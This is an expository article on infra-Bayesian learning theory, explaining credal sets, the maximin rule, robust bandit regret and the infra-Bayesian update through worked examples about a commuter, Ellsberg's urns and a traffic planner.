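# Infra-Bayesian hypotheses: learning with convex sets of environments

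## Why a learner might need hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their surroundings exactly. It represents a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions over what may happen, whereas Bayesian theory uses a single distribution. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges a course of action by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed the theory since 2020 as part of a research programme on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

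A set of distributions can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. But if the set is very wide, almost every action has a terrible worst case, and the agent has little reason to prefer one action to another. A narrow set, on the other hand, may exclude what the world actually does. The usefulness of such sets therefore depends largely on how wide each one can be, and how many an agent can consider at once, before worst-case reasoning stops it from acting or learning.

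### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting for these questions is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called "arms", after the levers of slot machines. Suppose a commuter chooses between a bridge and a tunnel every morning. Her reward is 1 if she arrives on time and 0 if she arrives late. She arrives on time with probability 0.7 by the bridge and 0.5 by the tunnel, independently each day. She does not know these probabilities, and she learns about a route only by taking it.

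The environment is the process that produces outcomes in response to her actions. It may in general depend on everything that has happened so far, though here it consists of two fixed probabilities. Her policy is the rule that gives her next choice for every history of choices and outcomes. Over 100 days, someone who knew the environment would always take the bridge and expect 70 punctual arrivals. A commuter who simply alternates expects 60. The difference of 10 is her regret, which over $T$ rounds is

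$$T\cdot\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $a$ ranges over the arms.

A more sensible policy is to try each route for ten days and then keep to whichever did better. The learner loses 0.2 on each of the ten tunnel days, or 2 in all, and if the trial favours the tunnel, it loses another 16 over the remaining 80 days. A longer trial makes that mistake less likely but means more days on the worse route. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews how well a learner can balance the two. With $K$ arms, good algorithms keep regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, and no policy can beat that order in every environment. Regret per round then shrinks like $\sqrt{K/T}$, so in the long run the learner does about as well as someone who knew the environment from the start.

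With thousands of arms, or a continuum of them, this guarantee is useless unless one arm's results carry information about others. The standard remedy is the linear bandit, in which each arm has a list of $d$ numerical features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Regret is then of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, however many arms there are.

### Realizability, and why it fails

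The commuter's guarantee holds only if some pair of fixed probabilities describes the two routes. The assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's exact models is called realizability. This assumption fails when there are roadworks, or when other drivers read the same traffic reports and crowd onto whichever route was quick yesterday.

Bayesian learners depend on realizability too. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior that assigns a weight to each of its models, and it updates those weights as evidence arrives. If the true environment has positive weight, the prior has a "grain of truth", and by a classical theorem the agent's predictions about what it will see under its own policy converge to the right ones. Without a grain of truth, the predictions may or may not converge to the right ones. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates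 this with a learner who watches coin flips, assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and initially considers all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, this learner puts the probability of heads on the next flip at $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable summary. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The estimate then never settles. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the face that has just been appearing, but that face does not appear at all in the next run, which is twice as long.

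Adding a model of doubling runs would fix this particular case. But according to Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, nobody can add enough models to cover the physical world, because an exact description would need an astronomical number of states, and a family of distributions that included the exact laws of physics would be intractably large. The agent is also part of the world it is trying to model. Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent, which makes the agent too complex to be included in its own hypothesis space.

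A reader of Gelb's essay challenged the step from "too complex to simulate" to "impossible to learn" with an example. An unknown function on graphs returns either the size of the largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest independent set (a group with no two joined). Both quantities are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner who may choose the graphs can find out which one the function returns with a single query. The learner submits $n$ points with every pair joined, and the answer is $n$ for clique or 1 for independent set. Someone in the same discussion accepted the example but thought it contrived. The agent would need a class of models that its designers can write down, that it can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe, and the person replying called such a class extremely implausible. This is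 a practical judgement that no theorem supports, but it seems sound for an agent that acts in the physical world.

Even in a small world, a learner's hypotheses may leave out the truth if the world contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in $H$ may itself lie outside $H$, so if Alice uses it, Bob faces an opponent he has ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains strategies for learning to do well against all its members. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes this problem as still open despite recent progress.

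### Learning without an exact model

Learning theorists have long known that their models are wrong, and agnostic learning is one of several ways they deal with this. It makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a given class. But useful classes are large, and Kosoy and Pathak observe that in the bandit version, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. There are about a million policies that turn left or right at each of twenty junctions, so the learner would need many millions of rounds before its average regret became small. For infinite classes, there are impossibility results. In reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situations the agent faces later, agnostic learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

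Another approach keeps the models and adds a term to the regret bound for their inaccuracy. In a linear bandit, suppose that the true expected reward of any arm may differ from the linear prediction by up to $\varepsilon$. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound for the version in which circumstances change from round to round: up to a constant factor, regret must grow as

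$$d\sqrt{T}+\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T.$$

The $d\sqrt{T}$ part is the ordinary loss from learning. The part with $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the number of rounds, so it adds the same loss per round however long the learner practises. With 16 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, that loss is about 0.2 per round, a fifth of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a guarantee with such an error term to circumstances that follow a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one.

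Appel and Kosoy object that $\varepsilon$ typically has to bound the error everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* answers part of this objection, since its bounds count only the error along the sequence of situations that arises, and its algorithm works without being given that error in advance. But the error stays large if a model is accurate about most of a situation and badly wrong about one recurring part. With only a single number for the distance between model and world, the learner has no way to rely on the accurate part alone.

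Adversarial bandits go further and let the rewards depend on the history in any way, even a malicious one. To keep the problem solvable, the theory adopts what Kosoy calls a "modest" goal, which is that the learner should not do much worse than the best single arm would have done if played in every round against the same sequence of reward assignments. For $K$ arms the achievable regret is again of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Because the comparison holds the sequence of assignments fixed, it ignores any change in other drivers' behavior that taking the bridge every day would have caused. When the arms form a continuum, the reward must still vary with the arm in some regular way within each round, for instance linearly.

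Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. In a simplified version, one road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the same district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The planner supposes that the expected traffic on the crossing road and the expected total number of leisure trips are unknown constants. How residents divide those trips between beach and cinema can change with the weather, the films on show or the light settings themselves, and may change abruptly when some setting passes a threshold. A stochastic bandit does not fit because it assumes a fixed distribution for each arm, and an adversarial bandit does not fit because a small change in the lights can produce a large change in the waiting time. The two constants are still well worth learning. A hypothesis that fixes them and leaves the division of trips open would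 describe what the planner can know.

Kosoy and Pathak note that robust bandits, in which each arm has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions, reduce to adversarial bandits when there are finitely many arms. The adversarial theory is enough for those problems, so the case for a new theory rests on choices with very many options and on decisions whose consequences carry over from one step to the next.

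### Knightian uncertainty and the maximin rule

The planner faces Knightian uncertainty about the leisure trips, which means having a range of possibilities but no probabilities for them. Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, published in 1961, isolates this kind of uncertainty. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they prefer either bet on Urn I to either bet on Urn II.

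No single probability accounts for this pattern. If a ball from Urn II is red with probability $q$, the bet on red is worth $100q$ and the bet on black $100(1-q)$. These add up to 100 whatever $q$ is, so they cannot both be below 50. If instead the probability of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and each bet is valued at its worst case, both bets are worth 40. The worst case is a red probability of 0.4 for the bet on red and 0.6 for the bet on black. The bets on Urn I are still worth 50.

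The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is a small example of a credal set, a non-empty closed convex set of probability distributions. Choosing the action with the best worst case is the maximin rule:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where $C$ is the credal set, $o$ the outcome and $r$ the reward. Convexity costs nothing here. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between the expected rewards under each, so adding mixtures to a set never changes its minimum.

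Randomising, however, can help this agent, though it never helps a Bayesian. An agent who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn II wins with probability $\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is, so its guaranteed value is 50, which is higher than for either bet alone.

The urns also show how the width of a set affects the value of a bet. If the interval shrinks to the single point 0.5, maximin becomes ordinary expected value. With an interval from 0 to 1, each bet on Urn II is worth nothing, so an agent who had to name a colour would pay nothing for either bet.

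Ellsberg's pattern is evidence of how people choose, but it doesn't show that their choices are rational. Gelb describes a thought experiment that supports set-valued beliefs more directly. Omega, an extremely good predictor, picks one of two yes-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian who assigns probability 1/2 to yes being the correct answer to each. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. He wins 1.10 dollars if he is right and loses 1 dollar if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 0.05 dollars by betting. But whichever answers he would give, the probability that both are right is only 1/4. Otherwise Omega, who foresees his answers, asks a question he will get wrong. His true expectation is $\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=-0.475$ dollars a round.

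Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every distribution with those probabilities for the two questions, including every way Omega's choice might be correlated with the answers. Any betting plan has a negative expected payoff under some distribution in the set, while declining has an expected payoff of zero under all of them, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by supposing that his own answer influences the truth, but that is an odd belief about causes. Answering by flipping a coin hidden from Omega would be better than declining, because random answers are right half the time and earn 0.05 a round on average. The argument therefore applies to agents who cannot hide such a coin flip from whoever is predicting them.

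### From credal sets to infra-Bayesianism

Doubts about single probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesian theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces them back to John Maynard Keynes, who held in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. In the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi gave credal sets their name. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that natural axioms on preferences lead to the maximin rule, and in 1991 Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around credal sets.

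Kosoy and Appel brought these ideas to the theory of reinforcement learning. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), posted under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, they hoped to learn some properties of the true environment instead of the environment itself. If the world is an endless string of bits, one such property is "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions that obey this constraint. The remaining bits may be anything, even the output of a process that no computer could reproduce.

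Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't spread a prior over the members of the set, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy replied that a prior over distributions averages out to one distribution, which makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. Any distribution the agent can compute with also has limited complexity, so a Bayesian agent is certain that the world is computationally simple, a belief Kosoy called "dogmatic". An infra-Bayesian agent can still weigh many hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a set, so the agent can learn and exploit a regularity without modeling everything around it.

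The 2020 posts covered a wide range of topics, including rules for updating beliefs and puzzles about agents who face a predictor. Results on how fast an agent can learn came later and in a narrower setting. In a master's thesis of May 2024, Kosoy introduced imprecise bandits, whose arms have unknown credal sets, and proved regret bounds for them. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a version in 2025. Also in 2025, Appel and Kosoy presented a more general theory at the Conference on Learning Theory and adopted the term "robust".

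The 2020 sequence now opens with a note that its notation is obsolete and a recommendation that beginners read Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part exposition begun in 2025. Kosoy and Pathak refer readers to David Dalrymple's *Imprecise beliefs*, a short introduction from July 2026, for more cases in which a single distribution is inadequate. Their own paper, from October 2026, examines whether a computer can do the learning in a reasonable time, which the earlier regret bounds did not address.

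## What one hypothesis asserts, and how evidence changes it

### A credal set for every action

A single credal set can describe the draw of a ball from an urn. An agent that acts has to know what may follow from each thing it could do, so an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. With $\mathcal A$ for the set of actions, $\mathcal O$ for the set of outcomes and $\square\mathcal O$ for the collection of all credal sets over outcomes, a hypothesis is a map

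$$M:\mathcal A\to\square\mathcal O.$$

One hypothesis about the commuter's routes might put the probability of arriving on time between 0.6 and 0.8 for the bridge, and at exactly 0.5 for the tunnel. Then $M(\text{bridge})$ is an interval of distributions, and $M(\text{tunnel})$ contains one distribution.

An environment $\theta$ gives a definite distribution $\theta(h)(a)$ over outcomes for each history $h$ and action $a$. Appel and Kosoy call it consistent with $M$ if

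$$\theta(h)(a)\in M(a)\quad\text{for every } h \text{ and } a,$$

and in that case $M$ is a true hypothesis. The condition applies to each round separately. The bridge's probability may be 0.8 on Mondays and 0.6 on other days, or it may drop to 0.6 whenever the commuter has taken the bridge two days running. It may follow no pattern that anyone could describe. But if it falls to 0.55 after even one possible history, the hypothesis is false. Since the condition is about probabilities, no single late arrival refutes it, and a month of late arrivals only makes it very hard to believe.

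Writers on the subject often describe an opponent called "nature", who picks a distribution from $M(a)$ in each round after seeing the history and the agent's action. This opponent need not exist, and Kosoy treats it as a mathematical way to express caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities. The order of moves still matters. For example, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's second urn gains nothing if nature picks the distribution after the coin has landed. The coin helps only if "toss a coin and bet accordingly" is itself one of the actions, with a credal set in which the ball is independent of the coin.

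The guaranteed value of an action under $M$ is

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where the agent knows the reward function $r$. For the commuter this is 0.6 for the bridge and 0.5 for the tunnel, so if she relied on this hypothesis alone she would take the bridge every day.

### Stronger and weaker hypotheses

The definition requires each set to be closed and convex, and neither requirement changes what an agent can guarantee. A closed set includes its boundary. Suppose an agent believes that the probability of a punctual arrival is strictly above 0.6. The distributions that fit this belief come arbitrarily close to 0.6 without reaching it, so the agent cannot guarantee anything better than 0.6. Adding the boundary point does not change the guarantee, and neither does adding mixtures, as with the urns. An agent can therefore replace any set of distributions with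 its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it, and make the same choices.

Setting $M(\text{bridge})$ to the two points 0.2 and 0.8 allows the probability to switch between them from day to day. Filling in everything between the two points therefore doesn't make the commuter lose a chance to learn a fixed probability, even when the same choice comes up many times. To express a fixed but unknown probability, one needs several hypotheses, one for each value it might have. The commuter can then find out which value is right over repeated trips.

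A hypothesis with smaller sets makes a stronger claim. If $M(a)\subseteq N(a)$ for every action, then every environment consistent with $M$ is also consistent with $N$, and $f^M(a)\ge f^N(a)$. The strongest hypotheses allow only one distribution for each action, as in an ordinary stochastic bandit. The weakest is the vacuous hypothesis, which allows every distribution for every action. It is true in every environment, but guarantees only the lowest reward each action could bring. The definition excludes empty sets because no environment could be consistent with them.

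Since hypotheses constrain the environment without fully describing it, several can be true at once. Suppose a trip over the bridge can end on time, slightly late or very late, and only arriving on time earns a reward. One hypothesis says the probability of being very late is at most 0.2, and another says the probability of being slightly late is at most 0.1. Neither alone guarantees any chance of a reward, because the first allows the commuter to always be slightly late and the second allows her to always be very late. If both are true, she arrives on time with probability at least 0.7. To get that figure from a single hypothesis, the agent needs the conjunction of the two, which assigns to each action the intersection of their sets.

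### The traffic lights in numbers

Kosoy's example of a city traffic planner shows how a partial hypothesis can be enough to make a decision. The city has a beach road, a cinema road, and a crossing road that meets both. The planner sets how long the lights stay green and red for drivers on the beach road ($b_g$ and $b_r$) and on the cinema road ($c_g$ and $c_r$). At each junction, the crossing road has a red light while the other road has a green one. The outcome is the amount of traffic on the beach, cinema and crossing roads ($y_B$, $y_C$ and $y_X$), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

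A driver on the beach road meets a red light with probability $b_r/(b_g+b_r)$ and then waits $b_r/2$ on average. Multiplying the two, adding up over all drivers and counting waiting time as negative reward gives

$$r=-\frac12\left(\frac{b_r^2\,y_B+b_g^2\,y_X}{b_g+b_r}+\frac{c_r^2\,y_C+c_g^2\,y_X}{c_g+c_r}\right).$$

Suppose the planner's hypothesis is that expected traffic on the crossing road is 0.4 and the expected total of leisure trips, $y_B+y_C$, is 0.6. For every setting of the lights, the credal set consists of all distributions with those two expectations. The reward is linear in the traffic, so for any given setting, expected reward depends only on expected traffic. The only relevant unknown is how the 0.6 divides between beach and cinema.

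If every light lasts one unit of time, the reward is $-(0.6+2\times0.4)/4=-0.35$. This figure holds however residents divide their leisure trips between the two kinds, because the reward depends only on the total.

Now suppose the planner shortens only the beach road's red light, to 0.5. The expected reward becomes approximately

$$-0.383+0.167\,y_B.$$

Beach drivers wait less, but drivers on the crossing road wait longer because the light at the beach junction is now red for them two thirds of the time. The reward is about $-0.28$ if all the leisure trips go to the beach and about $-0.38$ if they all go to the cinema. The change increases the reward only if more than a third of the trips go to the beach. Its guaranteed value is $-0.38$, so a planner who follows the maximin rule does not make it.

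A Bayesian planner who expected an even split would shorten the light and expect about $-0.33$. That would be the better decision if residents did split evenly. But residents know the light settings before they set out, and the hypothesis allows their choices to depend on those settings in any way. Years of records from the old lights would not show how residents would respond to the new ones.

The decision also depends on how much the hypothesis leaves unspecified. The table below gives guaranteed values under three assumptions, all with expected crossing traffic of 0.4.

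| Assumption about leisure trips | All lights last 1 | Beach red light lasts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0.6, any split | −0.35 | −0.38 |
| Total of 0.6, at least half to the beach | −0.35 | −0.33 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 on each road | −0.70 | −0.57 |

If the planner knows that at least half the trips go to the beach, shortening the light becomes the better choice. It is also better when the planner knows nothing about leisure traffic, because the worst case is then a full load on both leisure roads, and the time beach drivers save outweighs the delay on the crossing road. Widening a credal set never raises guaranteed values, but its effect on the choice is harder to predict because it depends on which distribution becomes the worst for each action.

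The model is crude, and the comparison covers just two settings. Halving all four durations would halve every wait in the model, because the formula leaves out queues and the time real traffic loses when the lights change.

### Constraints on whole histories

So far each hypothesis has constrained every round separately, but some regularities link different rounds. Suppose roadworks will close the bridge on at most ten of the next 100 days, and the bridge is never slow when it is open. It might be closed on any given day, so a hypothesis that treats days separately has to allow a closure every day and cannot guarantee even one on-time arrival. But because there are at most ten closures, someone who takes the bridge on all 100 days is sure to be on time at least 90 times.

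To state such a constraint, the theory uses a map from policies to credal sets over whole histories of actions and outcomes. It calls this map a crisp causal law. ("Crisp" marks the use of credal sets, as opposed to the more general objects described below.) One way to build a law is to start from a set $E$ of environments. If $\theta^\pi$ is the distribution over histories that results when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, the law is

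$$\Lambda(\pi)=\text{closed convex hull of }\{\theta^\pi:\theta\in E\},$$

and the guaranteed value of $\pi$ is the lowest expected total reward over the distributions in $\Lambda(\pi)$. For example, suppose an action leads to outcome 0 with probability 1/12 in one environment and with certainty in another. Under a policy that begins with this action, the probability that the first outcome is 0 may then be anything from 1/12 to 1.

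Different sets of environments can produce the same law. For example, an agent might choose once between actions 0 and 1, with a set of two environments, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. Adding a third environment, where the outcome copies the action, changes nothing the agent could observe or guarantee, because this environment behaves like the first if the agent picks 0 and like the second if it picks 1. This holds for deterministic policies, which the theory normally uses, treating a random choice as an explicit action like the coin toss above. Both sets have the same crisp causal law because the law specifies only what may happen under each policy, not how that relates to what would have happened under another.

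The map $M$ from actions to credal sets can also cover behaviour over several steps. Appel and Kosoy point out that an "action" may be a complete policy for an episode, and the "outcome" may be everything that happens during it. For example, a robot that chooses a policy each morning and reviews the whole day each evening fits the original definition.

### How separate conditioning can spoil a plan

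An agent often has to act again after seeing only part of a history, so it must work out what its hypothesis implies for the rest. The obvious method, which can go wrong, is to use Bayes' rule to condition every distribution in the credal set on what the agent has seen, and then apply the maximin rule to the results. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) illustrate the problem with a small example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*.

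Suppose the commuter has to guess whether the bridge is open and earns 1 if she is right. She knows it is open with probability 2/3. Before guessing, she hears a traffic bulletin that is either green or red, but she knows nothing about how the bulletins relate to the bridge. Her credal set therefore contains every joint distribution of bulletin and bridge in which the bridge is open with probability 2/3.

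Her best plan in advance is to guess "open" whatever the bulletin's color, which guarantees 2/3. Now she hears a red bulletin and conditions each distribution on it. The probability that the bridge is open becomes 0 in a distribution where the bulletin is red exactly when the bridge is closed, and 1 in a distribution where it is red exactly when the bridge is open. The set contains both of these, along with distributions that give every probability in between. Either guess now has a worst case of 0, so the best she can do is toss a coin, which guarantees 1/2. A green bulletin would have led her to the same conclusion.

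So she will abandon her plan whichever bulletin she hears, and she can foresee this before she turns on the radio. Judged in advance, tossing the coin guarantees 1/2 and her plan guarantees 2/3, so she would pay up to 1/6 not to hear the bulletin. Statisticians call the widening of her beliefs "dilation". Her choices also violate dynamic consistency, which requires that someone who prefers one way of continuing to another after an observation should also have preferred it in advance, as part of the whole plan. A Bayesian with a single distribution always meets this requirement.

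Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict to two different games against a bookmaker. If the bookmaker must choose a distribution from the set before the bulletin, the original plan is right and remains right after the bulletin. If the bookmaker may choose after the bulletin, conditioning gives the right answer. Which game the agent is in depends on whether the relation between bulletin and bridge is already settled when the bulletin arrives, not on the maximin rule.

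Conditioning is safe if the set is "rectangular". In this example, that means the set contains every distribution made by taking the probabilities of the two bulletins from one member, the probability of an open bridge given red from another, and the probability given green from a third. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for a rectangular set, any rule that is best after conditioning was also best in advance. An agent could make its set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. This would make the commuter consistent, but her set would then contain every joint distribution of bulletin and bridge, so it would be useless as a hypothesis. She would lose the 2/3, the one thing she knew, and her guarantee would fall to 1/2.

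### Affine measures and the infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps the narrower set and two pieces of information that conditioning each distribution separately discards. The first is the probability each distribution assigned to the observation. If one assigned it 0.5 and another 0.01, conditioning them separately treats the two equally afterwards. The second is how much reward the agent would have collected under each distribution if it had observed something else.

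Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the update for problems with finitely many outcomes. Its basic object is an affine measure, a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$ made of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda\ge0$ and an offset $b\ge0$. For a reward function $f$ on histories, its value is $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of affine measures, with some conditions of closure and convexity, and its value is that of its worst member:

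$$\mathbb E_\Psi[f]=\inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b\big).$$

The set $\Psi$ is normalised so that $\mathbb E_\Psi[0]=0$ and $\mathbb E_\Psi[1]=1$. A credal set is the special case in which every member has scale 1 and offset 0.

Let $L$ equal 1 on the histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the others, and let $g$ be the reward that the agent's plan earns on the histories now ruled out. The first step of the update is

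$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)g]\big).$$

The update restricts each measure to the part that agrees with the observation, without scaling it back up, and increases the offset by the expected reward from the part it removed.

If the commuter sees a red bulletin, $g$ is the reward they would have received by guessing "open" after a green one. The table shows the calculation for the two extreme distributions.

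| | Red exactly when closed | Red exactly when open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure left on "open" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Measure left on "closed" | 1/3 | 0 |
| Offset from the green branch | 2/3 | 0 |
| Value of guessing "open" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Value of guessing "closed" | 1 | 0 |
| Value of tossing a coin | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Guessing "open" is worth 2/3 under every distribution in her set, because the offset includes any measure the red branch lacks. Guessing "closed" has a worst case of 0, and flipping a coin has a worst case of 1/3, so she keeps to her plan.

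The second step restores the normalisation. It subtracts the smallest offset from every offset and then rescales, so that the value of a function $f$ after the update is

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\Psi[Lf+(1-L)g]-\mathbb E_\Psi[(1-L)g]}{\mathbb E_\Psi[L+(1-L)g]-\mathbb E_\Psi[(1-L)g]}.$$

In the example, the smallest offset is 0 and the denominator is 2/3, so guessing "open" now has the value 1. This means that guessing "open" gives her whole plan the same worst-case value as a certain reward of 1 after a red bulletin would, although she could still be wrong. The rescaled values rank the remaining options correctly, but they are no longer success rates.

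If $\Psi$ contains a single distribution $\mu$, expectations are additive, and the terms with $g$ cancel:

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\mu[Lf]+\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)g]-\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)g]}{\mathbb E_\mu[L]+\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)g]-\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)g]}=\frac{\mathbb E_\mu[Lf]}{\mu(L)}=\mathbb E_\mu[f\mid L].$$

This is Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the minimum of a sum is generally not the sum of the minima, so $g$ stays in the formula. The update is undefined when the denominator is zero. For a single distribution, that happens when the observation had probability zero. For a larger set, it can also happen when the worst case is the same whatever reward the agent earns after the observation.

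Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule in 1993, which they stated in terms of preferences among actions. The first step of the infra-Bayesian version is linear, so it creates no new corners in a set of affine measures. Aryal and colleagues could therefore write a program that stores and updates only the corner points.

The agent's beliefs now depend on its rewards and plans, which one might object to because a Bayesian can state beliefs without mentioning goals. The commuter, having heard a red bulletin, might also wonder why she should care what reward she would have got after a green one. The two bookmaker games provide a partial answer. If the relation between bulletin and bridge was fixed beforehand, she can use the green branch to work out which distributions could really hurt her plan, and ignoring it lowers her guaranteed value by a sixth of a point.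 If something could change that relation after the bulletin, she should toss the coin. Another reason to prefer the consistent rule in a theory of learning is that regret counts reward from the first round onwards, so an agent that keeps abandoning good plans can have high regret.

The same dependence on $g$ appears when an agent spreads a prior over several hypotheses. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the denominator above, which serves as the observation's probability. If a hypothesis allows that probability to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the multiplier is 0.2 when the agent would have earned nothing without the observation and 0.6 when it would have earned 1. A hypothesis that allows a range of probabilities therefore has no fixed likelihood, and how strongly the same evidence counts against it depends on $g$.

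Updating a credal set usually gives its members different offsets, so the result is an infradistribution but no longer a credal set. A full theory of updating therefore needs infradistributions, but the regret results below need only credal sets. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, each hypothesis constrains every round separately, which makes it rectangular from one round to the next. Whatever happened yesterday, $M(a)$ still contains everything that may happen today, so conditioning on the past leaves the set unchanged. Evidence instead changes the agent's view of which hypotheses are true. A commuter who has crossed the bridge on 100 days and arrived on time on only 40 has strong grounds to reject the hypothesis that her chance of arriving on time was at least 0.6 every day, and she can turn to another hypothesis with a lower range.

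## Regret against the guaranteed value, and what counts as learnable

### The standard of comparison

A commuter who drops one hypothesis and turns to another has already lost something on the days she relied on the wrong one. To measure such losses, the theory compares her with someone who knew a true hypothesis from the start and acted on its guarantee. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy $\pi$ against a hypothesis $M$ over $T$ rounds as

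$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

Regret is $T$ times the best guaranteed value minus the policy's expected reward in environment $\theta$, where the outer maximum sets $\theta$ to the environment consistent with $M$ in which the policy does worst.

For the commuter whose hypothesis puts the probability of arriving on time between 0.6 and 0.8 by the bridge and at 0.5 by the tunnel, the standard for 100 days is 60 punctual arrivals. If she alternates, she can expect as few as 55, so her regret is 5. If she always takes the bridge, her regret is 0. When the bridge's probability is 0.8 every day, always taking it gives her 80 expected punctual arrivals, and the expression in brackets is $-20$. The maximum over environments is never negative, though, because some consistent environment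 always produces the worst distribution for whatever action she picks.

Dividing by $T$ and rearranging gives, for every true hypothesis $M$,

$$\text{average expected reward}\;\ge\;\max_a f^M(a)-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)}{T}.$$

This holds for each true hypothesis separately, so it holds for the one with the highest guaranteed value. Suppose a class has eleven hypotheses, one for each $p=0,0.1,\dots,1$. Each puts the bridge's probability at $p$ or more and leaves the tunnel's unconstrained. The bridge's real probability varies between 0.72 and 0.9. Every hypothesis up to $p=0.7$ is then true, so a learner whose regret over 10,000 days is at most 200 against each of them can expect to arrive on time on at least 68% of days. The learner doesn't need to be told which hypotheses are true, and the result holds whether or not anyone is trying to make it late.

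The inequality guarantees only a minimum. If the tunnel were quick every day, a commuter with these eleven hypotheses could ignore it forever without regret. The inequality also does not combine hypotheses. If her class contains the two earlier limits, on arriving slightly late and on arriving very late, but not their conjunction, she can be late every day and still have no regret.

### Why the theory does not use hindsight

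Work on adversarial learning usually measures regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, as in adversarial bandits. This is reasonable with a few arms. But when each round is an episode of $H$ steps, a policy can react to everything that has happened so far in the episode, and there are so many such policies that one of them will do very well in hindsight by luck.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a simple example. In each episode, a player and an opponent both choose 0 or 1 at each of $H$ steps, and the player earns 1 if their choices match at the last step. The opponent chooses all its moves at random, so no player can expect more than 1/2 per episode. Suppose $H$ is 21 and they play 1,000 episodes. There are about a million possible sequences for the opponent's first 20 moves, so probably no more than one or two of them will have occurred twice. In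 hindsight, a policy that recognises each opening sequence and plays the move that followed it would have earned nearly 1,000, while the player can expect only 500. Regret against the best policy in hindsight therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is comparable with $2^H$.

Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved a similar bound for decision processes whose rewards and transitions an adversary sets in each episode. With a number of states proportional to $H$ and a fixed number of actions, regret against the best policy in hindsight over $T$ episodes is at least of order

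$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H\,T},\;T\}.$$

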